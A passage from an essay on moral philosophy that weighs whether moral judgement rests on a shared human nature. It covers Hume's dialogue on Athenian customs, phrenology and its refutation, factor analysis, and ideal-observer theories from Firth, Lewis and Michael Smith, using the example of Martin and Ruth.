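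The narrator protests that such manners are barely compatible with human nature. Palamedes then reveals that he has been describing the Greeks, especially the Athenians, under invented names. Athenian law let a man marry his half-sister, and Athenian parents abandoned unwanted infants. Usbek's murder stands for that of Julius Caesar, whose assassins the Athenians honoured with statues. The narrator wrongly doubted the story, though he responded much as the *Enquiry* recommends. Hume could answer that the *Enquiry* is about motives, while Palamedes has described only customs, but a listener cannot always tell at once which of the two a strange story is about.

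The narrator retaliates by describing the French as they might appear to an Athenian. In his account, they are proud of seducing their friends' wives and think it a merit to love a king who imprisons them. They will kill a close friend over a joke, but would rather row in the galleys than kill themselves. Palamedes happily accepts the description because it helps his case. He argues that if two such civilised nations would each despise the other's best men, moral judgements must rest chiefly on fashion, custom and law.

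The narrator answers by comparing the cases to two rivers. The Rhine flows north and the Rhone south, but both rise in the same mountain and are driven by gravity, and their directions differ only because the ground slopes differently. He then looks for the equivalent of the slope in each case. An Athenian father who killed his child would say that he loved it and thought the poverty it would inherit worse than a death it could not fear. The assassins of a tyrant, the narrator says, valued public liberty and saw no other way to recover it. He grants that duelling is absurd and barbarous, but says that duellists pride themselves on courage, honour and friendship, which people everywhere admire.

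The narrator concludes that people praise a quality only because it is useful or agreeable, either to the person who has it or to others. Nations differ because they disagree about what is useful, or because different things really are useful to them. A people at war will value military virtues more than a people at peace, and luxury that would ruin a Swiss may encourage industry in a Frenchman. Custom may also incline people early on towards the useful or towards the agreeable. The narrator claims only that people start from the same moral principles, not that they all reason well from them, and that better reasoning and wider experience can correct their mistakes.

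This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that opposite customs must express opposite natures. Two parents may love their children equally and treat them in opposite ways because they disagree about the facts. Explanations of this kind can also be tested. If the Athenian father killed his child from fear of poverty, rich fathers should have done it less often, and he should have stopped when his prospects improved. Hume does not carry out such tests, and without them a sympathetic motive is easy to invent. Anthropologists and psychologists have since compared many more societies than he could.

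Hume's shared principles are also very broad. Nearly anything that people praise will seem useful or agreeable to somebody, so it is hard to find evidence against the theory. Palamedes challenges it by contrasting the philosopher Diogenes, who hardened himself in order to need nobody, with the devout mathematician Blaise Pascal, who sought suffering for its own sake and tried to be indifferent to his closest relatives. People admired both men as models. Hume's narrator replies that these are "artificial" lives, and that an experiment that succeeds in air may fail in a vacuum. He says that people under the influence of religious superstition or philosophical enthusiasm are out of their natural element.

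But gravity works in a vacuum too, so if moral principles are like gravity, they should explain Pascal as well. The exception is also large, since Palamedes has just said that modern religion governs people's whole conduct, including their thoughts. If Hume sets aside everyone whose approval religion has shaped, he leaves out much of the Europe he knew. Although he compares many people, he still has to decide which of them count, and a devout reader could reply that irreligious people are the artificial ones.

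Even if he is right about the principles, they do not determine how much weight each should have. The narrator thinks the French have given up some domestic happiness for easy and sociable company. He calls both good but hard to combine. An Athenian and a Frenchman could agree about all this and still choose differently. So could Martin and Ruth, if he thinks a friend's comfort is worth a week of his time and she thinks it is worth only a day of hers.

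### The phrenologists' complaint

Hume compared people mainly to find what they had in common, whereas the phrenologists began with how they differed. *The Pseudoscience of Phrenology* (Bauerle, 2026) reports that Franz Joseph Gall recalled that some of his classmates with unusually good memories for words also had bulging eyes. He inferred that a special area at the front of the brain served verbal memory. He eventually listed 27 faculties and thought that animals shared 19 of them. His pupil Johann Spurzheim raised the total to 35.

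Spurzheim, in *A View of the Philosophical Principles of Phrenology* (1825), complains that philosophers were satisfied with general words. They explained everything a person did by "understanding" and "will", just as zoologists explained everything an animal did by "instinct". Spurzheim says there must be several kinds of understanding, as there are several species of bird for a naturalist to tell apart, since a great painter may be no musician and a fine mathematician may have no gift for poetry. He thinks there must be several kinds of will too, because the same faculty cannot make us love both ourselves and our neighbours.

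Spurzheim also believes that systems of philosophy differ because philosophers have different combinations of faculties. One philosopher places virtue in prudence and another in benevolence, while others trace every action to vanity or self-esteem. Each takes his own way of thinking and feeling for the best because it appears so in his own consciousness. Spurzheim writes that "he errs who assumes himself as a measure of the absolute nature of man". He warns against assuming that one's own strongest feeling is the strongest in mankind, or that others lack what one lacks oneself.

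Spurzheim applies this to conscience. He says that moralists who call conscience the most severe judge of criminals imagine that criminals feel what the moralists themselves feel. Butler would look for a stifled conscience in the remorseless foreman, but Spurzheim would suspect that Butler was describing his own remorse.

George Combe makes a narrower point in a dialogue between a philosopher and a phrenologist in Combe, Simpson and Combe's *Selections from the Phrenological Journal* (1836). His phrenologist says that nobody could discover the organs of the brain by "reflecting on consciousness". That is correct, since people can think for a lifetime without learning that they have a brain, but it does not imply that philosophers mistook their own character for everyone's. Combe did believe that people best understand the faculties that are large in themselves, as his dispute with Spurzheim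 over concentrativeness showed. Yet he respected earlier moralists. In the preface to his most popular book, *The Constitution of Man and Its Relation to External Objects*, he says that he is following the plan of Hutcheson, Adam Smith, Reid and others, with new light from phrenology. So the accusation that philosophers had made themselves the measure of man is clearly Spurzheim's, and these texts don't justify attributing it to Combe in the same form.

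Spurzheim's remedy is to leave oneself out of the inquiry entirely and observe how each faculty acts and in what circumstances. This is harder than he suggests. He tells the observer to begin "in the conviction" that all the essential faculties belong to human nature, which one would expect the observations to establish. He also wants people to judge themselves and others by a single standard of absolute good and evil, but that leaves open how anyone knows the standard. Spurzheim, who grew up speaking German, thinks that languages that often change their word order are more logical than those that seldom do, and cites French as having a fixed habit of putting the fact first. He may be right about French, but a French speaker could reasonably have asked whether he was using his own mind as the standard.

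### Characters and skulls

The phrenologist in Combe's dialogue describes a method that sounds quite scientific. He mentions Sir Charles Bell, the anatomist who found that cutting one set of nerve fibres destroyed movement and cutting another destroyed feeling. Nobody can cut people's brains this way, but the phrenologist says that natural variation partly replaces the experiment, because people have different amounts of each part of the brain. He tells the philosopher to choose people he knows to differ extremely in one trait and compare their heads. If the corresponding organ does not differ obviously, the phrenologist will give up the cause.

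The phrenologist infers character from the head by assuming that a larger organ produces a stronger trait and that a healthy skull takes its shape from the brain beneath it. He places cautiousness, for example, under the middle of the parietal bone, towards the back of the side of the head. He claims that many thousands of observations have confirmed this and none has falsified it.

The plan sensibly starts with traits that are easy to notice and looks for a sign that other people can measure. The phrenologist offers the philosopher casts and callipers and invites him to refute the doctrine. Introspection allows no such test, because Ruth cannot give Martin an instrument for checking her motives.

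The phrenologists chose their cases badly. According to Bauerle, Gall placed the organ of murder above the ears because he found a bump there in meat-eating animals, a student who liked torturing animals, a public executioner and a butcher. But a butcher may be gentle and have simply inherited his shop. More importantly, the list has no count of kind people with the bump or cruel people without it. If 9 in 10 butchers and 9 in 10 bakers have the bump, it is not evidence of cruelty, however many butchers Gall examines. An observer who knows he is examining an executioner may also feel a bump that he would miss on a baker.

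### How the theory survived its exceptions

The phrenologists had ways of explaining the exceptions they met. When the philosopher in Combe's dialogue objects that anatomists have shown skulls with irregular surfaces, the phrenologist replies that those skulls were diseased or extraordinary. This could be fair if anatomists could identify the disease without first checking whether the skull fitted the theory.

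Spurzheim's reply was more flexible. He held that faculties influence one another, so one may be active because others excite it, or inactive because others restrain it. A man with a large organ of acquisitiveness need not be a thief, since he may be charitable or afraid of punishment. If only one of two thieves will rob a church, on this view he has the smaller organ of veneration. With 35 faculties there are 595 possible pairs and 6,545 possible groups of three, so a phrenologist who already knows a man can usually find a combination that explains his behavior.

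Faculties may well influence one another. Courage can make a greedy man more dangerous, and fear can make him honest. Such an explanation becomes worthless only when the phrenologist chooses it after learning how the person behaves. He could have tested the rule about church robbers by examining the heads of thieves whose crimes he did not know and judging which had robbed churches.

A similar difficulty affects claims about what everyone has. The English philosopher John Locke had argued that people have no innate ideas or principles, partly because some children, adults and whole nations seem to lack them. Spurzheim agreed that ideas and principles are not innate, but he thought the capacities behind them are. He therefore rejected Locke's reason, saying that people who show no sign of a faculty may have an underdeveloped organ for it.

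Taken with what he says about the influence of other faculties, this gives him an answer in every case:

| | The trait appears in conduct | The trait does not appear |
|---|---|---|
| Large organ | The organ is active | Other faculties restrain it |
| Small organ | Other faculties excite it | The organ is undeveloped |

Suppose Spurzheim says that everyone has benevolence, and Ruth shows none. He can say that her organ of benevolence is undeveloped if her head is flat over it, or that pride or caution is holding her benevolence back if her head is prominent there. He concedes that a very large organ is difficult to suppress, so cases of the second kind should be uncommon, but he gives no figure, so no number of people like Ruth would refute him.

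People sometimes do have undeveloped capacities. A child who has never seen a book cannot read, but most such children learn when taught, which is good evidence that they already had the capacity. Spurzheim could support his claim in the same way if he said what would make Ruth benevolent and it then worked. If nobody can say what would develop the faculty, saying that Ruth has it in an undeveloped form is hardly different from saying that she doesn't have it.

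### Experiments on animals and scans of scalps

In *Phrenology Examined* (1846 in English), the French physiologist Pierre Flourens attacks the claim that each faculty has its own place in the brain. He reports experiments in which he removed different parts of animals' brains. Without the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, an animal lost control of its movements, and without the cerebral hemispheres it lost its intelligence. He then removed the hemispheres slice by slice. He could cut a large slice from the front, back, top or side without destroying intelligence, but as he cut further, it gradually weakened and finally vanished. He says that when one faculty disappeared they all did, and concludes that they all occupy the same place.

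Flourens adds that Gall's explanations are only words, which can fit anything. Gall gave each faculty its own memory, judgement and imagination, which made each faculty a small mind. Flourens thinks this leaves out the single understanding that we feel in ourselves when we speak of the soul. He is using introspection to refute people who had warned against it. The feeling is weak evidence, since a mind made of many parts might still feel like one.

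Flourens's experiments badly damaged phrenology, but his conclusion went too far. Later in the century Paul Broca and Carl Wernicke linked particular areas of the hemispheres with language. Bauerle remarks that Gall was right that different parts of the brain do different things, though he was wrong about which parts do what and about the skull. Even if Flourens's results had been correct, they would not have shown that there is only one faculty, because kindness and cleverness could depend on the same tissue and a person could still be kind without being clever.

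*An empirical, 21st century evaluation of phrenology* (Parker Jones, Alfaro-Almagro and Jbabdi, 2018) tested whether bumps on the head correlate with character traits, which Flourens's slicing could not do. The study used scans of 5,724 people aged 45 to 78 from UK Biobank, a large British health study. A computer traced the outside of each head, aligned the heads so that the same point could be compared between people, and measured the curvature at 40,962 points.

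For 23 of Gall's 27 faculties, the researchers found a rough substitute in the participants' questionnaires and test results. They used lifetime number of sexual partners for the impulse to propagation, and how often people ate beef for the instinct to murder. They admit that they chose these matches in a humorous spirit. They then dropped 12 faculties because too few participants belonged to the relevant group, usually an occupation. One was benevolence, for which they had planned to use charity workers.

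The analysis adjusted for age, sex and the number of comparisons. With 40,962 points, about 2,000 would pass the usual one-in-twenty test by chance even if head shape were unrelated to eating beef. A phrenologist who felt enough heads for enough traits would also have found matches by chance. After correcting for the number of comparisons, Parker Jones and colleagues found no significant relation between head shape and any of the faculties they tested. The uncorrected pattern for number of sexual partners was strongest at the front of the head, but phrenologists had put the corresponding organ at the back.

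A defender of Gall could fairly object that eating beef is a poor measure of cruelty. The study therefore could not have detected every relation between heads and characters, and it provides no evidence about compassion. But another of its tests does not depend on these substitute measures. The researchers measured how much folded brain surface lay beneath each point on the scalp and compared it with the curvature above. The folding explained very little of the curvature. If the shape of the scalp is so weakly related to the brain beneath, a phrenologist cannot find the organs by touch even if they exist.

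### Comparing people without measuring skulls

Psychologists continued to compare people after they abandoned phrenology. Francis Galton asked people how vividly they could picture things in their minds, and in 1904 Charles Spearman used the correlations between children's results in different subjects to argue that the results reflected a common general ability. Spearman's work led to factor analysis, a family of methods for explaining many measurements by a smaller number of underlying differences between people.

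As an illustration, four people answer five questions about themselves on a scale from 0 to 10. The numbers are invented and much tidier than real ones.

| | Comforts people in tears | Visits the sick | Enjoys parties | Chats on trains | Avoids being burnt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Martin | 9 | 8 | 3 | 2 | 10 |
| Ruth | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 10 |
| Clara | 9 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 10 |
| Owen | 3 | 2 | 9 | 8 | 10 |

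The analyst first works out how far each person is from the average on each question. The average for comforting is 6, so Martin is 3 above it, Ruth 3 below, Clara 3 above and Owen 3 below. The differences for visiting are exactly the same. To find the correlation between two questions, she multiplies each person's two differences, adds up the results, and divides by a number that measures how much the answers vary:

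r = Σxy / √(Σx² × Σy²)

Here x and y are a person's differences from the two averages, and Σ means "add up over everyone". For comforting and visiting, the formula gives 36 / 36, or 1, the highest possible correlation. For comforting and parties, the products are −9, 9, 9 and −9, which add up to 0, so the correlation is 0. Parties and chatting have a correlation of 1.

Psychologists then use factor analysis to look for a few hidden quantities, called factors, that would produce these correlations. In the usual version, each answer equals the average for that question, plus the person's score on each factor multiplied by how strongly the question depends on that factor, plus a remainder that the factors do not explain. Two factors, which we might call warmth and sociability, are enough for the first four questions. Martin is warm but unsociable, Owen is sociable but not warm, Clara is both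 and Ruth is neither. Nobody had to name these traits beforehand or look for bumps on the skull, and another psychologist can question other people to see whether the same pattern appears.

In the last column, everyone scored 10, so everyone's difference from the average is 0. The correlation between avoiding burns and comforting people is therefore 0 / 0, which is undefined, and the analyst has to leave out the question about burns. Yet avoiding burns is the only thing in the table that all four people do to the same degree. A method based on differences between people cannot detect a faculty that everyone has equally.

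For the same reason, the analysis cannot detect compassion that all human beings share. Suppose that 3 points of everyone's score for comforting come from this shared concern for others. Without those points, the scores become 6, 0, 6 and 0. Their average is now 3, but Martin and Clara are still 3 above it, and Ruth and Owen are still 3 below, so the correlations and factors stay the same. The results would therefore be identical whether Ruth had the ordinary human share of compassion or none, and they show only that she is less warm than Martin.

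The analyst can also look at the averages, but a score of 3 depends on how hard the questions were and how Ruth uses the scale, so it doesn't measure three units of compassion. If the question had been whether she would step over a crying child to catch a bus, she might have seemed as kind as anyone.

Factors are not necessarily faculties, either. We could replace warmth and sociability with their sum and their difference, and these would fit the same table equally well. The sum would be a general liking for people, highest in Clara and lowest in Ruth. The difference would be a preference for people in trouble over people enjoying themselves, highest in Martin and lowest in Owen. We can't tell from the numbers which pair is more basic. Gall and Spurzheim disagreed about whether there were 27 faculties or 35. Modern psychologists have much better data and explicit rules, but they too must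 rely partly on judgement when they choose how many factors to keep and what to call them.

A factor also describes a group of people and may not describe how any one of them works. Martin's free time is limited, so when he does more comforting, he does less visiting. He might score 10 for comforting and 7 for visiting on Monday, then 8 and 9 on Tuesday. His averages are still the 9 and 8 in the table, and the two activities are still perfectly correlated across the four people. But in Martin's own life one goes up when the other goes down, so it would be wrong to conclude that "warmth" is a single force inside him that drives both.

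An investigator looking for a faculty that everyone has equally must vary something other than the person. She can offer each of the four a hot pan and a cold one, and see that they all treat the two differently. She could look for shared compassion by comparing how each person responds to someone in pain and to someone comfortable. Injury can also create a difference between people, as when Broca's patients lost a power of speech that nearly everybody has. The phrenologists looked for people who stood out, so Spurzheim's conviction that every essential faculty belongs to human nature could not have come from their comparisons.

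## Taking qualified judges as the standard

Several philosophers have proposed that the standard for moral judgement is a mind in good condition for judging. On this view, moral judgement works much as it does in many ordinary matters, where people rely on a well-placed judge rather than on themselves or the average person. A cook with a heavy cold, for example, asks somebody else to taste the soup. A questionnaire can show that Ruth is a colder person than Martin, but not which of them is the better judge of what one owes a sick friend.

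### Hume's true judges

Hume defends this view about the arts in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757) and partly extends it to morals. He first warns that people agree less than they seem to. Everyone praises elegance in writing and justice in conduct, but partly because the words themselves express praise. Homer and the French writer Fénelon both admired prudence, but Homer's Ulysses lies even when he gains nothing, while Ulysses's son in Fénelon would risk his life rather than lie. Martin and Ruth could also agree that a good friend is considerate but disagree about nearly every case.

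A sceptic will say that a feeling about a poem cannot be wrong. An opinion can be false because it refers to something outside the mind, but a feeling refers to nothing beyond itself, so a thousand people may all feel differently about one poem and all be right. Hume replies that nobody believes this when two writers differ greatly in merit. Ranking the minor poet John Ogilby with Milton would seem as absurd as thinking a molehill as high as Tenerife. But Hume thought it just as absurd to rank Bunyan with Addison, and most later readers have preferred Bunyan, so a strong sense of absurdity can mislead even a good critic.

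Hume starts from the bodily senses. A man with a fever does not trust his palate, and a man with jaundice does not trust his eyes about colours. We take a thing's true colour to be the one a healthy eye sees in daylight. Hume thinks the mind also has sound and defective states, and that if people in the sound state largely agree, we can take our standard from them.

Hume illustrates one part of soundness with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste a barrel of wine. Both call it good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. Everybody laughs at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong. The kinsmen's palates were just as fine before the key was found, but the key proved it to the others. Each kinsman also missed what the other tasted, which is a reason to consult more than one good judge.

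Critics of poetry can't settle a dispute by emptying a barrel, as happened with the wine tasters in Hume's story, so he suggests another way to convince a bad critic. Show him a general principle, illustrate it with works in which he feels its effect himself, and then show that it applies to the work that did not move him. He will have to admit that the fault is his. Suppose Ruth sees no harm in telling her sick friend what his medicine cost her. She may remember how she felt when an aunt told her the price of a birthday present. If she sees that her friend was in the same position, she has a reason of her own to think that she missed something. The method cannot help with someone who has never minded such a remark.

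Hume says a true judge has five qualities. He has good sense, which lets him see how the parts of a work serve its purpose, and delicacy, which lets him notice small qualities in a mixture. He has practice in the art and has compared many works of different kinds. He is free from prejudice, so he can adopt the point of view the author wrote for. Hume's standard of taste is the joint verdict of such judges. He thinks that the principles of taste are nearly the same in everyone, but that few people are in a condition to apply them well. He can therefore treat the verdict of a few people as authoritative and still say that it expresses a nature common to all.

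Hume admits that even true judges will differ, because they have different temperaments and belong to different periods and countries. A man may prefer Ovid's love poetry at twenty, Horace at forty and perhaps the historian Tacitus at fifty. English and French audiences do not enjoy a Roman comedy whose heroine never comes on stage. When neither side is to blame for such a difference, Hume says, we look in vain for a standard to settle it.

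He does not extend this tolerance to morals. He excuses Homer's princesses for carrying water, but counts the inhumanity of some of Homer's heroes as a real fault in the poetry. He says he cannot share the poet's feelings about them and ought not to try. He also complains that Paris audiences applaud a scene in Racine's *Athalie* in which a zealot rages at a priest of Baal, and thinks a London audience would not be moved by it. He relies on confidence in his own moral standard to tell an innocent custom from a vicious one, but the Parisians were presumably confident in their standard too.

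### Adam Smith's spectator and Mill's experienced judges

Hume's friend Adam Smith thought that each person can learn to imagine a qualified judge, so people don't have to search for a rare real one. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), he compares selfishness to a trick of perspective. From his study, a distant mountain looks smaller than the window, and he can compare their sizes only by imagining himself about equally far from both. Our own interests likewise look large because they are close to us. Smith's example is a man who would lie awake tonight if he expected to lose his little finger tomorrow, but would sleep soundly after hearing that an earthquake had swallowed a hundred million people in China.

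Yet hardly anyone would let those millions die to save his finger. Adam Smith thinks that benevolence is too weak to explain this. In his view, the man is restrained by the thought of an impartial spectator who knows the circumstances, has no stake in them, and would see that the man is only one of a multitude. Butler had argued that conscience has authority over a person's other motives, and Adam Smith adds an account of how conscience can correct the person's partiality.

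The spectator would help Martin and Ruth in different ways, without requiring either of them to feel more than they do. Martin could ask whether a stranger who knew that the sick friend was also his employer would admire his week of nursing as much as he does. Ruth could ask whether a stranger would think her spoilt holiday as important as her friend's fever.

But people learn to imagine the spectator from other people. Adam Smith says that someone who grew up alone could no more judge his own character than his own face, because he would have no mirror. If his neighbours share a prejudice, the spectator he imagines may share it too. Smith saw this danger, and observes that long custom led even Plato and Aristotle to accept the killing of newborn babies. He also distinguishes being praised from deserving praise, so the spectator can overrule popular opinion, but a person who has known only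 one community may find it hard to imagine what a better judge would think.

In the second chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1863), John Stuart Mill argues that some pleasures are better in kind than others, not just more intense or longer-lasting. His judges are people who have experienced both of the pleasures being compared. If all or nearly all of them prefer one, apart from any feeling that they ought to, and would not give it up for any amount of the other, it is the higher pleasure. If they disagree, the majority decides. Mill thinks they will choose pleasures that use the intellect, the imagination and the moral feelings. If a fool or a pig disagrees, he says, that is because they "only know their own side of the question".

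The test is fair when someone knows both sides, as a person who has lived in two cities can compare them. But plenty of people read poetry when young and prefer drink later. Mill answers that they have lost the capacity for the higher pleasure, which happens easily when hard work or bad company keeps them from exercising it. That is sometimes true, but if he infers the loss only from their preference for drink, he is explaining away exceptions, as Spurzheim did when he called a missing faculty undeveloped. He would need other evidence of the loss, such as the drinker no longer being able to follow a poem he used to understand.

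Martin may say that Ruth has never cared about a friend for the friend's own sake, so she cannot compare that pleasure with her own. Ruth could turn the same test against him by answering that he has never known the peace of not caring. If both are right, neither is a competent judge, and they would have to ask someone who had cared about friends in this way at one time and not at another.

### Three modern definitions

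Twentieth-century philosophers made the qualified judge part of a definition. Roderick Firth, in *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952), proposed that to call an act right is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain favourable way. An ideal observer has these characteristics:

- He is omniscient about all facts that are not ethical. If he had to know which acts are right as well, the definition would be circular.
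- He is omnipercipient, which means that he can imagine all those facts as vividly as if he were perceiving them.
- He is disinterested, with no stake of his own and no favourites.
- He is dispassionate, in that he does not feel emotions like jealousy or personal hatred towards particular people.
- He is consistent, and reacts to the same act in the same way every time.
- He is otherwise normal, so he resembles ordinary human beings in whatever the other conditions leave open.

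The philosopher Jason Kawall defends ideal observer theories against the worry that we can't find out how an all-knowing observer would react, since nobody can imagine knowing everything. At least part of an answer seems easy, because although Martin can't know everything, he can learn one thing he had overlooked and see whether it changes his mind.

In *The Benevolent Ideal Observer Theory*, Campbell (2018) explains that Firth called his theory absolutist because it contains no terms whose meaning varies with the speaker. If Martin says it was wrong to neglect the friend and Ruth says it was not, they are making opposite claims about the same observers. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) counts this in the theory's favour, because many theories that analyse moral claims in terms of somebody's attitudes have trouble explaining how two people can really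 disagree.

Ruth might accept that an ideal observer would approve of nursing her friend, and still not see why she should do it. Philippa Foot asked why moral requirements should differ in this respect from those of etiquette. A man can know that etiquette requires him to answer a third-person letter in the third person, and not want to. Michael Smith discusses her challenge in his part of the symposium *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston, 1989). He favours theories that analyse value as a disposition to take a favourable attitude in suitable conditions. If Ruth believes that *she* would want to help her friend if she saw the matter clearly, she will find that belief harder to ignore.

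Lewis (1999), in the reprint of his part of *Dispositional Theories of Value*, offers a definition of this kind. Something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. Nolan (2021), in *What Would Lewis Do?*, explains Lewis's terms. To value something is to desire to desire it, so an addict who desires a drug but wishes he didn't does not value it. The ideal conditions are those of full imaginative acquaintance, in which a person vividly imagines what it would be like to have the thing. So if Ruth fully imagined a life of disinterested friendship and then wanted to want it, she would be disposed to value it, even if she feels nothing for her friends now.

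Michael Smith's 1994 book *The Moral Problem* gives a stricter definition, which he restates in *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (Smith, 2024). Something is desirable in itself if and only if everyone whose beliefs and desires were immune to reasoned criticism would converge in desiring it for its own sake. To be immune, a person must be free from ignorance and error about how to get what he wants, and must want the means in proportion to the ends. He must imagine vividly what he wants, and his basic desires must be suitably general and form a coherent, unified set. Smith added convergence because people could meet all these conditions and still want quite different things, and he didn't want what is desirable to vary from person to person.

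He also sees this improved self as an adviser, not as someone to copy. A perfectly patient Ruth would sit by the bed all night. If the actual Ruth would be shouting at her friend by midnight, the patient Ruth might advise her to hire a nurse. Some proposals for AI systems similarly rely on what people would want if they knew more.

### Choosing the qualifications

Whoever chooses the judge's qualifications seems to need a standard already. If Martin lists the qualifications, he will include compassion, and the judge will agree with him. Ruth would include detachment.

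Hume faces a version of this problem when he asks where to find true judges and how to tell them from pretenders. He answers that these are questions of fact. People may argue about whether a critic is prejudiced, but everyone agrees that prejudice makes a critic worse. Firth's list has a similar defence, since each item answers a complaint people already make about one another's judgements, such as "you don't know what happened" or "you only say that because he is your brother". Martin and Ruth can both accept that a judge who knows how the sick friend felt is better placed than one who doesn't, although they cannot predict which of them the judge will support.

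This reply is convincing for knowledge and freedom from bribes, but less convincing for some of the other qualifications. Hume says that a crude painting would delight a "peasant or Indian", who has seen nothing better. Anyone can agree that a critic should compare many works, but an Indian weaver may have compared far more textiles than Hume had, and Hume does not consider whether that would count. Even impartiality is open to dispute. Nolan quotes Lewis's complaint that a fully universal ethics is "a betrayal of our particular affections". Firth can answer that an observer who favours nobody can still approve when people give special care to their own friends, but Lewis might still object to a judge who has no friends.

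Compassion is the hardest qualification to agree on. Firth leaves it out, saying in a passage Campbell quotes that a compassionate man may be a better person without being a better moral judge. He thinks compassion helps judgement by contributing knowledge and disinterestedness, which his observer already has. Campbell disagrees. He holds that something is morally valuable if and only if, and because, it produces a suitable response in an observer who is properly informed, rational, benevolent and "otherwise minimal". A benevolent observer cares impartially about the welfare of conscious creatures for its own sake, and a minimal one has only as much psychology as the other conditions require.

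Campbell is recommending a concept and gives theoretical reasons for adopting it. He does not claim to be analysing what people already mean by moral words, so he can admit that he chose benevolence because of what he thinks morality is for. That removes the circularity, but Ruth may decline the recommendation. She is more likely to accept Firth's shorter list, because she disputes less of it, but it may leave more questions unanswered.

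### A warm judge and a cool judge

Kawall notes that Richard Brandt embraced the ideal observer approach in his early work. In a 1955 reply to Firth, Brandt raised the possibility that two observers might have every quality Firth requires and still react differently because they have different temperaments.

Suppose a parish can afford either a night nurse for a man who will spend his last three weeks in pain or a festival that 400 people will enjoy. Two judges know all the facts, imagine them vividly, reason equally well and have no connection with the parish. They differ only in how strongly they feel compassion. The warm judge gives the man's pain a weight of 10 and the festival a weight of 6, so she approves of the nurse. The cool judge feels half as much compassion, so he gives the pain a weight of 5 and the festival the same 6, and approves of the festival. If he felt half as much about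 everything, his weights would be 5 and 3, and he would agree with her. The difference in compassion matters because each judge weighs compassion against another concern.

Hume would have to decide whether the cool judge has a defect or only a different temper. The judge has no defect by Hume's five marks of a qualified judge, so the difference looks blameless and there is no standard to settle it. But Hume blames a lack of humanity wherever he finds it, and he gives no rule for telling when coolness becomes inhumanity.

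Adam Smith answers that the proper strength of a passion is whatever an impartial spectator can go along with, which usually lies in a middle range. He also finds too much kindness easier to forgive than a hard heart, so he would probably side with the warm judge unless she were far outside that range. But to say where the range lies, he has to assume how much an ordinary spectator feels.

Mill thinks we should compare two pains, or a pain with a pleasure, by asking people who have had both, so neither judge's compassion matters to him. He would look for people who have lain awake in agony and have also enjoyed festivals, and then estimate which choice produces more happiness overall. If the warm judge has never been ill, Mill would have little reason to consult her.

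On Firth's theory, the result depends on whether both judges are normal. If they are, then not every ideal observer would approve of hiring the nurse, and not every one would approve of holding the festival. Neither choice is right, although the parish still has to spend the money. Firth's best reply is that such a case would never arise, because anyone who vividly imagined three weeks of pain would be as moved as the warm judge. This is plausible about many people who seem callous because they haven't thought. But a skilled torturer knows very well how his victim feels. Vivid imagination does not guarantee that two people will care equally unless it includes caring by definition, and in that case Firth has put compassion into his list after all.

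Firth's successors have disagreed about how much this matters. According to the encyclopedia article *Ideal Observer Theories of Ethics*, Thomas Carson developed a version in 1984 that allows ideal observers to disagree, while Charles Taliaferro argued in 1988 that there is no reason to expect disagreement. Carson's approach seems safer to me, but it gives up part of what made Firth's theory attractive.

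 On Carson's approach, Martin and Ruth may each have an ideal observer on their side.

Campbell's benevolent observer would not be divided in this way. He cares only about welfare, which includes both the man's pain and the villagers' pleasure. The right choice is therefore the one that does more for welfare, and a judge who gives extra weight to pain because it moves her more departs from the standard as much as one who gives it too little. Campbell accepts that his theory leads to a form of utilitarianism. Someone who thinks the dying man has a special claim on the parish would say that Campbell has built the wrong answer into the judge.

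Lewis's theory gives a less obvious result, because on his view to value something is to desire to desire it. The cool judge may wish that the man's pain moved him more. If the two judges differ only in what they feel, and both want to feel as the warm judge does, they value the same things. If each is content with his or her own temperament, they may still both value relief from pain and festivals, and differ only about which matters more. Nolan points out that Lewis declined to say how to balance values against each other, so Lewis's theory would not settle what the parish should do.

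On Michael Smith's 1994 definition, if both judges are immune to every other reasoned criticism and still differ, neither choice is more desirable in itself than the other. Smith could answer that one of them must have an incoherent or arbitrary set of desires. The cool judge might think his own pain more important than a festival and have no reason to treat the man's pain differently. But he may be just as cool about his own pain, and then it is hard to see how his desires would be incoherent.

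### Who "we" are, and who is normal

Firth's "normal" and Lewis's "we" both bring back the question of whose mind counts. If "normal" means typical, the ideal observer's verdict depends on what most people happen to be like. An illness that made most people callous would make the ideal observer callous too, and might make it right to hold the festival. If "normal" means as a human being should be, Firth needs to know how much compassion a human being should have, which is what Martin and Ruth were arguing about. Hume's comparison with a healthy eye has the same weakness.

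A defender of Firth can reply that the word "normal" makes little difference, because most of the differences between people may no longer affect their verdicts once they know everything and favour nobody. The defender can also let "normal" refer to people as they actually are, so that a future epidemic of callousness would change people without changing what is right. This prevents the absurd result, but people in that callous future could protect their own standard in the same way, by letting "normal" refer to themselves.

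Lewis acknowledges a similar problem. He denies that his theory makes different things valuable whenever people's dispositions differ, but he admits that it "comes too close for comfort". He also has to say how many people "we" includes. If it includes everybody, one person with an unusual disposition could prevent something from being a value. If it includes only people who are alike in the relevant way, Martin speaks for warm people and Ruth for cold people, and they no longer contradict each other. Nolan says that in the extreme case, someone who talks about value may be speaking only for himself.

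Lewis's best defence is that nobody can tell in advance how many people "we" includes. Perhaps nearly everyone who fully imagined disinterested friendship would want to want it, and Ruth is unmoved only because she has never tried to imagine it. If so, "we" includes nearly everyone, and the theory gives Martin and Ruth a common standard. If not, Lewis would say that they have discovered a real difference between them, which a theory of value should not obscure.

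Michael Smith tried to avoid the problem by requiring all fully rational people to agree. But in 1994 he worked out what people mean by moral words by treating himself as a representative member of the public, which is close to the argument from one's own mind. Smith now allows that ordinary moral thinking may be more diverse than he imagined, and says his earlier route "leads to a dead end". He still accepts a dispositional theory of value but wants to base it on what it is to be an agent, a being that can know the world and satisfy its desires in it. Like Descartes, he starts from the discovery that he exists. He argues that nobody could know this without being an agent, and that all reflective agents are subject to the same moral requirements.

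If this argument succeeds, it will not matter whether Ruth is typical or sound, because the requirements apply to anyone who can think and act. She can check the beginning of the argument in her own case, just as she could check Thompson's claim that human beings think and feel pain. But she already knew she was an agent when she said she cared only about herself, so she may reasonably ask which step requires her to care about anyone else.

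## Whether there is a single human nature at all

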